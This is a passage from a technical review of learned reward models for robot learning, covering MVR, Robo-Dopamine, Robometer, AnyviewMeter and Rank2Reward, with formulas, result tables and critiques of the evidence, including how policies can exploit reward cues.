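More importantly, the slope of the bonus with respect to f(s) is 0.5 at a tie, so the robot still has an incentive to raise its score after matching its best clips, and this incentive fades only as it surpasses them. If the state scores differ by only about 0.1, the slope stays between 0.475 and 0.525, and the bonus is practically a fixed multiple of f(s). This resembles adding similarity to the reward with a fixed weight, the practice that MVR was meant to improve on.

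The paper reports that the bonus fades. In 100 attempts at a sitting task, the size of the bonus over the last 100 steps of successful attempts fell to about 23% of its value early in training. Under the formula, the penalty is at most 2.13, and 23% of that is 0.49, less than the 0.69 for a tie. So either those final states scored at least 0.46 above the average reference state, or the program scales the bonus differently from the formula. The higher scores are possible because a reference clip also includes the moments before the robot sits down. Replacing the comparison with the plain score f(s) lowered the results on three humanoid tasks, so the comparison with past clips seems to help even if the explanation is incomplete.

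In the sitting task, the task reward is high whenever the robot is close to the chair, including when it sits on a chair leg, leans on the chair or perches on its edge. With the visual bonus, these poses get a lower reward. In the same 100 attempts, f had a correlation of 0.96 with success but only 0.22 with the task reward. ViCLIP's raw similarity already had a correlation of 0.91 with success, so most of f's information about success came from the frozen model.

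### Nineteen simulated tasks

Luo and colleagues tested MVR on nine tasks from HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid stands, walks, runs, climbs stairs, sits or balances, and on ten Meta-World arm tasks. They compared it with two algorithms that use only the task reward (TQC and DreamerV3) and two that add a visual reward. VLM-RM adds the similarity between single images and the text, and RoboCLIP adds one video similarity at the end of each attempt. The table gives each method's average rank among the five, where 1 would mean first on every task.

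| Method | Average rank, humanoid | Average rank, Meta-World | Average success, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVR | 1.67 | 1.50 | 54% |
| RoboCLIP | 2.89 | 2.00 | 51% |
| TQC | 3.11 | 2.20 | 44% |
| DreamerV3 | 3.56 | 3.90 | 28% |
| VLM-RM | 3.78 | 2.40 | 47% |

MVR came first on five humanoid tasks and passed the benchmark's success threshold on six. On walking it averaged 927 points out of 1,000, while TQC averaged 511. No method solved the stairs or the two balancing tasks. On simple balancing, VLM-RM scored 654, more than twice MVR's 300. That fits the difference between the two methods, because balancing means holding one pose, which a single image can show.

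The margins on the arm tasks are small. Four of the five methods solved the same three tasks every time, so only the other seven tasks separate these four. MVR leads RoboCLIP by 3 points, and each figure comes from five training runs with widely varying results. Luo and colleagues suggest that dense visual guidance helps less on short tasks with one object on a table. They also chose the weight w for each task from three values, whereas TQC has no such setting to tune.

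According to the paper's text, MVR did worse than plain TQC on four of the 19 tasks. The main result tables contain only two such tasks, climbing stairs (209 against TQC's 283) and pushing a block backwards (50% success against 60%). An appendix table gives different returns for MVR, including 581 instead of 749 for running and 757 instead of 861 for the easier sitting task. With those numbers, MVR also falls below TQC on these two tasks, which brings the count to four. Given this discrepancy, and because the humanoid results average only three runs, gaps of 100 points are weak evidence of a real difference. Luo and colleagues think that MVR sometimes hurts because ViCLIP learned mostly from videos of people.

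With the visual bonus alone, MVR's returns stayed below 10 on all four humanoid tasks that Luo and colleagues tried, while the full method scored 735 to 919. Someone therefore still has to write a reward for each task, though a simpler one worked on Meta-World. There, MVR reached 51% success with only the simulator's success signal and the visual bonus, compared with 44% for TQC with the full hand-written reward. The paper has no run of TQC on the success signal alone, so it is unclear how much the bonus contributed.

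### One camera against four

Luo and colleagues report that going from one view to four raised the return by 98 points on running, 96 on walking over slopes and 98 on the harder sitting task. These gains match the gap between MVR and a version that uses only the camera at 90 degrees. They also tested the other three cameras alone:

| Task | Average of the four single cameras | Best single camera | Random choice of camera (MVR) |
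|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 922 | 931 | 919 |
| Run | 676 | 875 | 749 |
| Slopes | 626 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit, harder version | 591 | 724 | 757 |

On running, the camera at 180 degrees beat the mixture by 126 points, and its three runs differed very little. On slopes and sitting, the mixture beat each camera used alone, though by less than the spread between runs. For standing, any one of the four cameras is enough. The best camera depends on the task. For sitting, the two side views worked best, probably because they show the distance between the robot and the chair. Mixing cameras avoids having to find the best one beforehand, but it can score much lower if one camera is much better than the rest.

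Luo and colleagues rendered four synchronised videos of each attempt and joined them before ViCLIP computed a similarity. This took four times as much computation and did worse than one random camera on all four tasks. On the harder sitting task, it scored 511, the same as no visual guidance. They think joining the views breaks up the motion that the model relies on. On Meta-World, a wrist camera raised success at pushing an object past a wall and unplugging a peg, but lowered it at three other tasks and slightly lowered the overall average.

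One humanoid task seems well suited to several cameras because the robot walks through a forest of thin poles that hide parts of it from every side. MVR scored 956 on this task and TQC scored 602, which shows that visual guidance helps there. There was no single-camera version for comparison, so it is unclear how much the extra views contribute.

### A comparator for two moments

*Robo-Dopamine* trains its reward model, a vision-language model with 3 or 8 billion parameters, on several views from the start. The input consists of the task in words, one reference image each of the start and the finished task, three images of an earlier moment, and three of a later one. At each moment, one camera in front of the robot and one on each wrist supply the three images. The model outputs a signed percentage, such as +15% or −4%, which Tan and colleagues call a hop.

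The labels come from annotated expert recordings, not from comparisons. People mark the key moments in a recording, such as the grasp and the release, which split it into stages. The program then samples the same number of frames from each stage and assigns them evenly spaced progress values from 0 to 1 across the recording. A two-second stage therefore counts for as much progress as a twenty-second one, which keeps a brief but decisive insertion from being underweighted.

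The hop between two moments with progress p and q is

(q − p) / (1 − p) if the robot moved forward, and (q − p) / p if it moved back

A forward hop is the share of the remaining task that the robot completed, and a backward hop is the share of its earlier progress that it lost. Going from a progress of 0.2 to 0.6 is a hop of 0.4 / 0.8 = +50%. Going back from 0.6 to 0.2 is a hop of −0.4 / 0.6 ≈ −67%.

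The program chains the hops to get progress for a whole attempt. Progress starts at 0. A hop of +50% takes it to 0.5, a hop of +40% covers 40% of the remaining 0.5 and takes it to 0.7, and a hop of −20% loses a fifth of that and leaves 0.56. The result stays between 0 and 1 however wrong the hops are, whereas adding up estimated differences could take it outside that range.

Errors still accumulate along the chain, so the program makes two more estimates. One is the hop from the start image directly to the current moment. The other is 1 plus the (negative) hop from the goal image to the current moment. The program then averages all three, so estimates of 0.56, 0.50 and 0.62 give 0.56.

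An optional check handles scenes unlike the training data, where the progress estimates from the start and from the goal tend to disagree. When they disagree, the program gives the new estimate a small weight and mostly keeps the previous progress value. With the sensitivity used in simulation, estimates of 0.48 and 0.52 get a weight of 0.88, and estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 get a weight of 0.04. The check resembles the ensemble of Christiano and colleagues, except that both estimates come from one network queried in two ways.

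### Training data and accuracy

Tan and colleagues trained the model on 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video, covering more than 100,000 recordings and 350 tasks. About 60% of the raw material shows real robots, 13% simulated robots, and 26% people using their hands, filmed from their own viewpoint. They balanced the samples so that large steps back are as frequent as small steps forward. Because the recordings show experts, most steps back are successful attempts played in reverse, which may not look like a real slip or collision.

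In the first test, the model had to put shuffled frames of unseen recordings in order. A score of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means chance. With densely sampled frames, the larger model averaged 0.94 with several views and 0.89 with one. The earlier reward model VLAC, which also predicts the progress between two images, scored 0.33. On the videos of people, one view and several gave identical scores, presumably because those videos have only one camera. The test is easy for this model because it uses the same kind of label as the training, the passage of time in successful recordings.

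For the second test, Tan and colleagues recorded 20 successful attempts, 20 partly successful ones and 20 failures on each of three real tasks (stacking blocks, folding clothes and clearing a desk). A fixed rule sorted the attempts into these three groups using the model's progress curve. The model sorted 167 of 180 correctly (92.8%) with several views and 151 (83.9%) with one. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, also got 151, and VLAC got 61, about what guessing would give. The 16 additional correct classifications are the clearest evidence in either paper that more cameras improve a model's judgments, because everything except the views was supposed to stay the same. When a hand covers the block in one image, the block is often still visible in another.

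### Training robots on the estimated progress

The obvious reward is the gain in progress at each step, Φ(next) − Φ(now), where Φ is the estimated progress. With discounting, in which each later step counts slightly less by a factor γ, this sum turns out to reward the robot for every step it spends at high progress. A robot that has almost inserted a plug then does best by getting there quickly and waiting, since going on might spoil things. Tan and colleagues use a known correction:

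r = success + γ · Φ(next) − Φ(now)

The discounted sum of the last two terms is always −Φ(start), whatever the robot does, so they can guide practice without changing which behaviour is best. With γ = 0.98, waiting at a progress of 0.8 now reduces the reward by 0.016 per step. MVR's bonus depends on the state in a way that doesn't cancel, so it might change which behaviour is best. This may be another reason it sometimes lowered the returns.

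However, the guarantee covers only the extra terms. The success signal is 1 when the model's own estimate reaches 0.95, so a robot that raises the estimate that high on a failed attempt will also receive it.

On eight real tasks, such as inserting a square block onto four pegs, closing a circuit and zipping a bag, the robots succeeded in 95.2% of attempts after about 150 practice attempts per task. Practice with only a success signal gave 68.0%, and imitating 50 demonstrations gave 9.8%. In simulation the method got 81.0% and the success signal alone 79.9%, so the progress reward only made learning faster there (395 attempts instead of 560). Tan and colleagues emphasise that the reward model needs a single demonstration to adapt to a new task, but the algorithm that trains the policy on the real robots starts from 20 to 30, and a person corrects unsafe movements during practice.

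On three of the real tasks they removed one part at a time:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.0% |
| Progress from chained hops only | 70.0% |
| Progress from the start image only | 65.7% |
| Progress from the goal image only | 62.5% |
| No adaptation to the task | 63.2% |
| Plain progress gain as the reward | 41.3% |

The form of the reward, not the quality of the progress estimates, caused the largest loss. Tan and colleagues observed that robots with the plain reward reached a good-enough state and stayed there, as expected from the mathematics. All these results are from Tan and colleagues themselves, and failures have since been found in independent benchmarks.

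### A hop and a difference of scores

A hop and the difference r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry model are both signed comparisons, but a hop measures the robot's progress, while the score difference determines how likely a teacher is to prefer A. A score difference of 0.5 means that a teacher would pick A 62% of the time. A hop of +50% means that the robot covered half of the remaining way. Progress also has a fixed 0 at the start image and a fixed 1 at the goal image, whereas Bradley-Terry scores leave both points open.

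When the two items are swapped, a difference of scores only changes sign, but a hop must also change size, as with +50% and −67% above. If the model predicted −50% for the return, the chained progress would end at 0.3, and the robot would seem to have gained 0.1 by going forward and back.

Like other direct comparators, Robo-Dopamine's network can make inconsistent predictions. Hops along two routes to the same state may disagree, and averaging the three estimates reduces the disagreement but does not eliminate it. MVR's scores avoid this problem, but ViCLIP processes each clip separately and may miss a difference of a few millimetres that a comparator with wrist cameras could detect. Neither network receives the camera positions, which other reward models take as input in the form of calibrated camera rays.

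## Adding camera geometry to a pretrained reward model: Robometer and AnyviewMeter

*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds camera positions to the input of Robometer, an existing reward model, and retrains a small part of that model for each task. Robometer (March 2026) is one of the few reward models for which researchers have compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a direct comparator.

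### One network with three outputs

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, start from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The input is an instruction and one or two videos of eight frames each. From these the network computes three things:

- progress, an estimate from 0 to 1 for each frame of the first video
- success, the probability at each frame that the task is complete
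- preference, the probability that the first video carries out the instruction better than the second

The network processes text and images as a sequence of small pieces called tokens. Liang and colleagues insert an extra token after each frame of the first video and compute progress and success from it. Each of these tokens depends only on the instruction and the frames up to that moment, so the model can reward a robot while it is still moving.

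Progress labels for a successful recording are based on time, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. This doesn't work for a failed recording. If the arm carries a marker most of the way to the pen holder and then drops it, someone would have to judge the progress in each frame. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt at the same task is better, so Liang and colleagues use failures mainly in comparisons.

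A program makes the comparisons from existing labels. It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts that people scored differently for partial success. It also pairs videos of two tasks under the instruction for one of them, as VLP does, and sets the progress label of the mismatched video to 0 throughout. Finally, it plays part of a successful video backwards, as in ReWiND, and labels the forward version as preferred.

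Comparisons also use recordings that end at unpredictable moments. In two of the largest such sources, which together hold about 145,000 videos, the camera often kept running after the task was done, so time is a poor guide to progress. Liang and colleagues use these videos only for comparisons.

The whole collection has 1,059,370 entries from 21 kinds of robot and from people working in kitchens. An entry is a video with a description, so one long recording can count several times. For example, 34,098 recordings of a two-armed robot supply 216,911 entries because each step of the task has its own description. The seven sources that include both successes and failures make up 13% of the collection, and nearly three quarters of their entries come from simulators. Training took 6,500 steps with 64 pairs each, for a total of 416,000 pairs. These contain at most 832,000 videos, so the network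 can't have processed every entry.

### A direct comparison instead of Bradley-Terry

Robometer's preference loss is the same cross-entropy as in the Bradley-Terry model, but the predicted probability is

P(1 ≻ 2) = σ(z)

where z is a single number that the network computes from both videos together. In the Bradley-Terry model, z would be the difference R(1) − R(2) between two separately computed scores. Robometer's preference output is therefore a direct comparator, and like others of its kind it may change its answer when the videos change places. The program assigns the two videos to the first and second position at random, which should discourage a bias toward either one.

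Such inconsistencies aren't part of the robot's reward, which is the progress estimate. The comparisons affect the reward only by changing the network's shared weights.

Liang and colleagues tried the Bradley-Terry loss as well. They argue that a direct comparison makes better use of a pretrained network because information can pass between the two videos before the network reaches a verdict. They tested the resulting progress estimates on recordings from three universities, none of which were in the training data:

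| Training | Rises with time | Ranks attempts | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons instead | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The first column of numbers is the correlation between estimated progress and time in successful videos. The second is the share of pairs of attempts that the final estimates rank correctly, minus the share they rank incorrectly. Without ties, 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are ranked correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. The last column is the average difference between the final estimates for successes and failures.

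Comparisons roughly doubled the ranking score, while the correlation with time hardly changed in the first three rows. Any estimate that climbs steadily does well on that correlation, even if it climbs during a failure. The ranking was hardly better with the Bradley-Terry loss than with progress labels alone. These results are good evidence for the direct comparator in this network, but they test the Bradley-Terry loss only as an aid to a progress estimate. VLP scored each video separately and still labelled about 97% of pairs correctly, though on an easier test of its own.

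The type of pair also matters. Without the rewound videos, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.48. It fell to 0.59 without pairs of different quality and to 0.56 without pairs from different tasks. The rewound videos, which a program made from successes, therefore improved the score more than the recorded failures did, even though the main argument for Robometer is that it can learn from failures. The recorded failures may have helped less because most of them are simulated and the test recordings are real.

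The preference output can also replace a VLM judge. On the same recordings, when two attempts differed in quality, it chose the better one 82.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for GPT-5 mini with the RL-VLM-F prompt. GPT-5 mini received only the final frame of each attempt.

### Robots that practise on Robometer's reward

In the most direct test of what the comparisons add to robot training, Liang and colleagues trained a simulated arm from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, using rewards from three versions of Robometer. The version trained with comparisons and failures taught both tasks with less practice than the version trained with progress labels only or the one trained without failures. It needed between a quarter and half of the practice that a plain success signal needed. They chose tasks that the success signal eventually teaches almost perfectly, so the result concerns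 how fast the robot learns, not whether it can learn the tasks.

Rewards from Robometer improved π0, a pretrained policy that takes images and text, on a real arm. π0's weights stayed fixed, and a small added network learned to choose the random numbers from which π0 generates its movements. The first task was to move a bowl from a tall dish rack to the table. After about 40 minutes of practice, success rose from 20% to 85%, while the same procedure with rewards from RoboReward reached 55%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. If the two rewards were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to Robometer about 4% of the time. On a second task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%.

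Much of that gap comes from the success output, because an attempt ended when the reward model judged it successful. During practice, RoboReward wrongly judged 45 attempts successful and correctly judged 6 successful, while Robometer made 18 correct success calls and no false ones. The two models also differ in their training data and in the form of their rewards, so the real-robot results don't isolate the effect of the comparisons. In independent tests, Luo and colleagues found in *CriticHack* that practice on Robometer's reward also increased the number of attempts on the wrong object.

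Liang and colleagues also used the comparator to search 615 unlabelled clips for those showing a given task. They compared every clip with every other and ranked the clips by their wins. Ranking by progress takes only one pass over each clip and also retrieved mostly relevant clips. On average, robots succeeded 4.5 times as often when they imitated clips retrieved with Robometer as when they imitated clips found by the best alternative search method.

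### When two scenes give the same picture

Robometer estimates progress from one camera's video at a time. In the experiments with fixed recordings, the policy received images from an outside camera and a wrist camera, but Robometer computed the reward from the outside camera alone. Tu and colleagues note that, from a single view, a cube resting on another cube can look much like a cube standing behind it.

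Suppose the cubes are 4 cm wide and the camera is 50 cm above the table and 50 cm in front of the lower cube. A cube on top has its centre 6 cm above the table. The line of sight through that centre also passes through the centre of a cube standing on the table 4.5 cm further back. The two cubes appear in the same place in the image, and the one at the back is only about 8% smaller, even though the robot has finished the stack in the first case and missed in the second. A camera at table height would show the difference.

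A reward can change when only the camera position changes. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares rewards for the same simulated attempts filmed from two places. ReWiND's reward changed by 18.5% overall, while the reward from the paper's own model changed by 3.2%.

More cameras help only if the program combines them well. Tu and colleagues ran the original Robometer on 30 simulated attempts at PickCube, a task in which an arm picks up a cube and moves it to a target. With the best single camera, its progress estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with true progress. Averaging the estimates from that camera and the worst one lowered the correlation to 0.43, and averaging five cameras gave 0.50. Giving more weight to cameras with a clearer view doesn't reliably fix this. It did worse than equal weights on a task where the arm inserts a peg.

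### Six numbers for a line of sight

An image patch shows what the camera sees along a line through space. If the camera is calibrated, meaning that its position, orientation and lens properties are known, that line can be calculated. It is usually described by six numbers called Plücker coordinates. Three give the direction d, a unit vector, and three give the moment m = c × d, the cross product of the camera's position c and d.

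Take a camera at (0, 0, 1), one unit above the origin, with a patch whose line of sight runs along the x-axis, so d = (1, 0, 0). The moment is

m = (0, 0, 1) × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0)

and the six numbers are (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Any other point on the line gives the same moment. With (5, 0, 1) in place of the camera's position, the cross product is again (0, 1, 0). The numbers therefore describe the line itself, and the length of the moment is the line's distance from the origin, here 1.

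Two lines with directions d₁, d₂ and moments m₁, m₂ have a reciprocal product:

d₁ · m₂ + m₁ · d₂

The product is zero exactly when the lines meet or are parallel. Suppose a second camera looks straight down, so that a line of sight is vertical, with direction (0, 0, 1) or (0, 0, −1). The sign doesn't affect whether the product is zero, so the table uses (0, 0, 1).

| Vertical line through | Moment | Product with the first camera's line |
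|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The first vertical line crosses the horizontal one at (2, 0, 1), so their patches could show the same point. The second vertical line misses the horizontal one by a distance of 1, so those patches can't. Two patches can have a product of zero without showing the same point, because the lines may be parallel or a gripper may block one camera's view of the crossing. All lines from the same camera position meet at the camera, so for one fixed camera the product is always zero and adds no information.

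*AnyviewMeter* uses the six numbers in two places. First, a small network turns them into a vector the same length as the patch's feature vector, and the model adds the two. The network's output starts at zero, so training begins with the original Robometer. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) had already fed the same kind of rays to robot policies.

The second place is attention, which lets tokens exchange information. Each token has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. The larger the dot product of one token's query with another's key, the more information the first takes from the second. In three of the network's 36 layers, Tu and colleagues add ray terms to both lists, with direction and moment swapped in the key. In the example, the ray part of the horizontal line's query is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and that of the first vertical line's key is (0, −2, 0, 0, 0,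 1). Their dot product is the two lines' reciprocal product, 0. The ray terms are scaled by a multiplier that starts at zero, so they have no effect until training changes it.

However, the product is an odd guide to attention. It is 0 when two lines meet and positive or negative when they miss, depending on the side on which they pass, so a high product doesn't mean that two patches show the same point. The model has to learn how to use the product during training, and Tu and colleagues note that the learned terms may not keep its exact form.

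The lines are also coarse. The network divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches and takes the line through the centre of each. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view, each patch covers a width of about 14 cm at a distance of one metre. The centre lines of two patches that contain the same cube will therefore usually miss each other by a few centimetres.

### Two cameras in one sequence

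Tu and colleagues put the videos from both cameras into one sequence, rather than estimating progress from each camera and averaging. The frames are ordered A1, B1, A2, B2 and so on, where A and B are the cameras and the numbers are moments in time. Robometer normally lets each token use only earlier ones. Under that rule, the tokens of B1 could use frame A1, but those of A1 couldn't use B1, although both frames show the same moment.

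The new rule, synchronous block attention, lets each token attend to all tokens from the same moment or earlier, but not to later ones. Each frame also has a progress token that collects information from that frame, and as an exception to the rule, the frame's other tokens can't attend to it. They can still attend to the other camera's progress token, which adds information from another view. The model computes its estimate from the last camera's progress token. None of this adds parameters to the network, but changing the order of the cameras may still change the estimate.

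A program then adapts Robometer to each task with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small corrections to them. The corrections have 74 million parameters, about 2% as many as the original network, and a full run takes about 3.6 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### Errors on four simulated tasks

Tu and colleagues generated 600 attempts at each of four tasks in the ManiSkill simulator. They took the progress labels from the simulator's state, so waiting does not count as progress. They tested each model on views from 16 cameras: some at angles like those in training, some further round the table, and some with a narrower field of view. In the two-camera tests, the second camera stayed in the same place. The table shows the average error in progress across all 16 cameras, on a scale from 0 to 1.

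| Task | Original Robometer, one camera | Fine-tuned on images, one camera | Fine-tuned on images, two cameras averaged | AnyviewMeter, two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.204 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| Push a cube | 0.246 | 0.102 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Stack two cubes | 0.292 | 0.142 | 0.146 | 0.046 |
| Insert a peg | 0.165 | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.029 |

On PickCube, the original model was off by 20 points out of 100. Ordinary fine-tuning on images cut the error to 11, and *AnyviewMeter* cut it to 3 or 4. Within each group of cameras, *AnyviewMeter*'s error was 41% to 69% lower than the error from averaging separate estimates from the same two cameras. The reductions were largest on the stacking task, where averaging didn't help at all. If one camera's image fits both a finished stack and a cube behind another, the average still includes the wrong estimate from that image.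 A network that processes both images together can learn to rely on the one that shows whether the cubes are stacked.

The fixed second camera may make the results look more general than they are. *AnyviewMeter*'s error on PickCube stayed between 0.033 and 0.037 wherever the other camera was placed. The model may handle any viewpoint, or it may rely mostly on the fixed camera. The tests didn't include a model that used only the fixed camera, which would have distinguished these explanations.

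Evidence from outside the AnyviewMeter tests also shows that combining views inside a network works. *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) reports that a model combining views from three cameras on a robot predicted progress better than any single view did, on every action tested. The best single view came from the robot's head.

### How much the rays contribute

Tu and colleagues also trained versions of the two-camera model without some of its parts. On PickCube, with one camera well outside the training angles, the errors were:

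| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Two separate estimates, averaged | 0.101 |
| Both videos in one sequence, no rays | 0.049 |
| The same with the new attention rule | 0.037 |
| The same with rays (AnyviewMeter) | 0.034 |

About three quarters of the total reduction comes from putting the videos into one sequence, and most of the rest from the attention rule. The rays account for about a twentieth, and they made the order of the estimates slightly worse on this test. Adding rays only to the patch features, without the attention terms, gave a larger error than no rays (0.040). Each number comes from one training run, so a difference as small as 0.003 may be due to chance.

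The attention rule also needed its exception to work reliably. The error on the stacking task rose from 0.052 to 0.079 without the exception and fell to 0.045 with it.

Rays matter more with one camera. On PickCube, the only task for which the paper reports this single-camera comparison, they lowered the error by 27% for camera angles like those in training, by 14% to 15% for angles outside that range, and by 21% for a narrower field of view. The models with and without rays used the same images and the same amount of training, so the rays are the only difference. The gain was largest for familiar angles, which suggests that the main benefit isn't helping the model work out what an unfamiliar view shows.

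Camera rays don't reveal objects hidden from the camera. If the gripper covers the cube, the rays give the model an exact line of sight only to the gripper. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models and found none whose output indicates that the view needed to judge the task is missing.

### Real cups and the limits of the result

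The real-robot test used a Franka arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. The three tasks were putting a cup on the plate of the same colour, picking up a cup, and stacking one cup on another. The average error over these tasks was 0.160 for the original Robometer, 0.103 for image-only fine-tuning with averaged cameras, and 0.081 for *AnyviewMeter*, about 21% lower than for image-only fine-tuning. This reduction was about the same on each task, although two of them had only eight test recordings. Tu and colleagues did not run a version without rays here, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the rays or from processing both videos together.

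The labels are also weaker than in simulation. Labeled progress rises evenly with time and reaches 1 at 95% of each recording, so a model could learn to count frames. To prevent this, the team played some clips backwards, froze others, and rewound others by a few frames before resuming, with labels that follow the frames shown. On reversed clips, *AnyviewMeter* put the frames in nearly the right order, scoring 0.90 to 0.93 out of 1, while the original Robometer scored 0.32 to 0.53. The recordings contained no real failures.

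The method needs an adapted model and a few dozen to a few hundred recordings for each task. Every camera must be calibrated, and the program must know a wrist camera's position at every frame. A one-degree error in a camera's orientation moves its line of sight by 1.7 cm at a distance of one metre. That may not matter much with patches several centimetres wide, but Tu and colleagues haven't measured the effect of real calibration errors. They also haven't trained a policy on the estimates, so it isn't known whether more accurate estimates help a robot learn.

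*AnyviewMeter* trains only on progress labels, without Robometer's preference loss or the Bradley-Terry formula. Its results therefore concern only the reward model's input, not whether camera geometry would help a model learn from comparisons. Tu and colleagues could have tested this with their simulated data. Of the 420 training attempts for PickCube, 84 were failures without progress labels, and they left these out of the training loss. Robometer's comparisons are designed for such recordings, and a program could have paired each failure with a success at the same task.

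## Testing whether learned rewards follow the task

Most evidence that a learned reward works is either that it agrees with labels held back from training, as VLP's did on 97% of pairs, or that a policy trained on it succeeds more often. Neither shows that the reward depends on the task. Held-back labels usually come from the same recordings and labelling rule as the training labels, so a cue that stood in for the task during training still predicts the labels in the test. A policy's success depends on its starting point, the learning algorithm and how it explores, as well as on the reward.

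### Labels taken from the clock

*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) fits a Bradley-Terry model to videos of a task without human comparisons. For any two frames from the same successful video, it labels the later one as preferred. It fixes the first frame's score at 0, so a later frame with score u is preferred to the first with probability σ(u). The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so a frame with a score of 1 gets a reward of −0.31 and a frame with a score of 3 gets −0.05.

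The labels are right if the demonstrator never pauses, slips or goes back, as the method assumes. In such videos, task progress and elapsed time increase together, so a score that rises with time fits every label, whether or not it responds to what the robot achieved. Testing on more videos of the same kind can't reveal whether it does. Liang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Robometer, also measured the correlation between scores and time in successful videos. They included a program that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time, and it got a perfect 1.000, higher than any of the real reward models they tried.

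Rank2Reward's scores can also be too high in places that no video shows. In a simple maze with two walls, Yang and colleagues found high scores in regions that the demonstrator never visited, and moving greedily toward higher scores didn't always lead to the goal. They therefore train a second network, a classifier, to tell the demonstrator's frames from the robot's own. With D as its estimate of the probability that a frame comes from a demonstration, the reward becomes

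r = log σ(u) + α · [ log D − log(1 − D) ]

where α sets how strongly the robot must stay near the demonstrations. Suppose α is 1. An unfamiliar frame with u = 3 and D = 0.1 gets −0.05 − 2.20 = −2.25. A frame with u = 1 that looks equally likely to come from either source (D = 0.5) gets only −0.31, so the robot no longer gains by seeking out the unfamiliar one.

A real arm learned six tasks with this reward, taking under two hours on each of the harder ones. When trained with a similar classifier but no ranking, it failed on three of the tasks and left 60% of the objects unswept in a fourth. So the ranking does guide the robot's practice. But the classifier also keeps the robot close to behaviour in which the task progresses over time, so these results don't show that the ranking would drop if the robot undid its work.

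### Cues that always appear together

Elapsed time is one example of a wider problem, causal confusion, in which a model learns a cue that accompanies the thing people care about. A small Bradley-Terry example shows how it arises. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features. The first is whether the drawer is open, with a value of 0 or 1. The second is whether the arm has moved back from the cabinet, with a value of 0 or 3 because the arm fills more of the image. In every training pair, the preferred attempt opened the drawer and moved the arm back, and the rejected attempt did neither. The gap between the two scores is then

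w(drawer) + 3 · w(arm)

The labels constrain only this sum. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes them in proportion to the feature values, so w(arm) ends up three times as large as w(drawer). When the gap reaches 4, the arm contributes 3.6 and the drawer 0.4. The model then gives each label a probability of 98%, and it does just as well on held-out pairs with the same pattern.

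During practice, the policy may learn to move the arm back without touching the handle, which scores 3.6. An attempt that opens the drawer but leaves the gripper on the handle scores 0.4. The model therefore gives a 96% probability that a person would prefer the failed attempt. More labels of the original kind wouldn't correct this.

A comparison between those two attempts would help, because the features differ in opposite directions. The annotator's reason might also help. If the annotator says "because the drawer is open", a program could add a comparison in which the arm ends in the same place both times. The reward gap is then w(drawer), or 0.4, so the model gives the right answer a probability of only 60%, and training raises that weight. In a real network, however, no single weight stands for the arm, and the program would have to work out which parts of the image the reason refers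 to. Asking about a named criterion, as Freeform Preference Learning does, doesn't solve this either. The criterion specifies what the label is about, but the network can still use the arm's position to predict the label.

### Attempts that people reject

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models need recordings of bad behaviour. They compared three models with human judgments of real robots. One was ReWiND, which they trained on expert demonstrations with a squared-error loss, so that its reward would match the fraction of time elapsed. It was also trained to output zero for altered videos. The others were Robo-Dopamine and GPT-5 with GVL, a prompt that asks a general-purpose model to estimate progress.

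The recordings came from RoboArena, where evaluators at several sites run different policies on the same task without knowing which is which, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues added up the rewards from each model over an attempt and checked whether the totals ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The models got 72% to 77% right on picking and placing, but their accuracy was in the low or middle 60s on reorienting objects and pouring, and 52% to 62% on tool use.

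In one recording from the team's robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards. In another recording, nuts spilled beside the plate while GVL and ReWiND raised their rewards frame by frame. Tian and colleagues point out that a lack of touch or force sensors can't fully explain this, because people judged the same attempts well without such data.

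Some of the disagreement may come from summing the progress estimates, because a slower attempt can collect a larger total. Reinforcement learning also sums rewards, so the experiment is still a fair test of these rewards as a training signal, but it may understate how well the models judge the end result.

RoboArena's evaluators also write short reasons for some of their preferences. To test whether these reasons help, Tian and colleagues had a language model condense them into descriptions of typical failures, which they added to GVL's prompt. The descriptions alone made little difference. Adding video of the failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where the mistakes were easy to see. On pouring and tool use, the gain was about 10%, but it required examples of the reward at each moment of a bad attempt.

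The program labelled those moments automatically. It asked GVL for ten versions of the rewards for a pair of attempts, kept a version whose totals agreed with the human preference, and used the rewards of the rejected attempt as the example. The result suggests that VLMs have difficulty connecting a reason in words to a particular movement. It is weaker evidence about training, because the team changed only the prompt and took the examples from the same tasks as the test.

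### Separating the task from its usual cues

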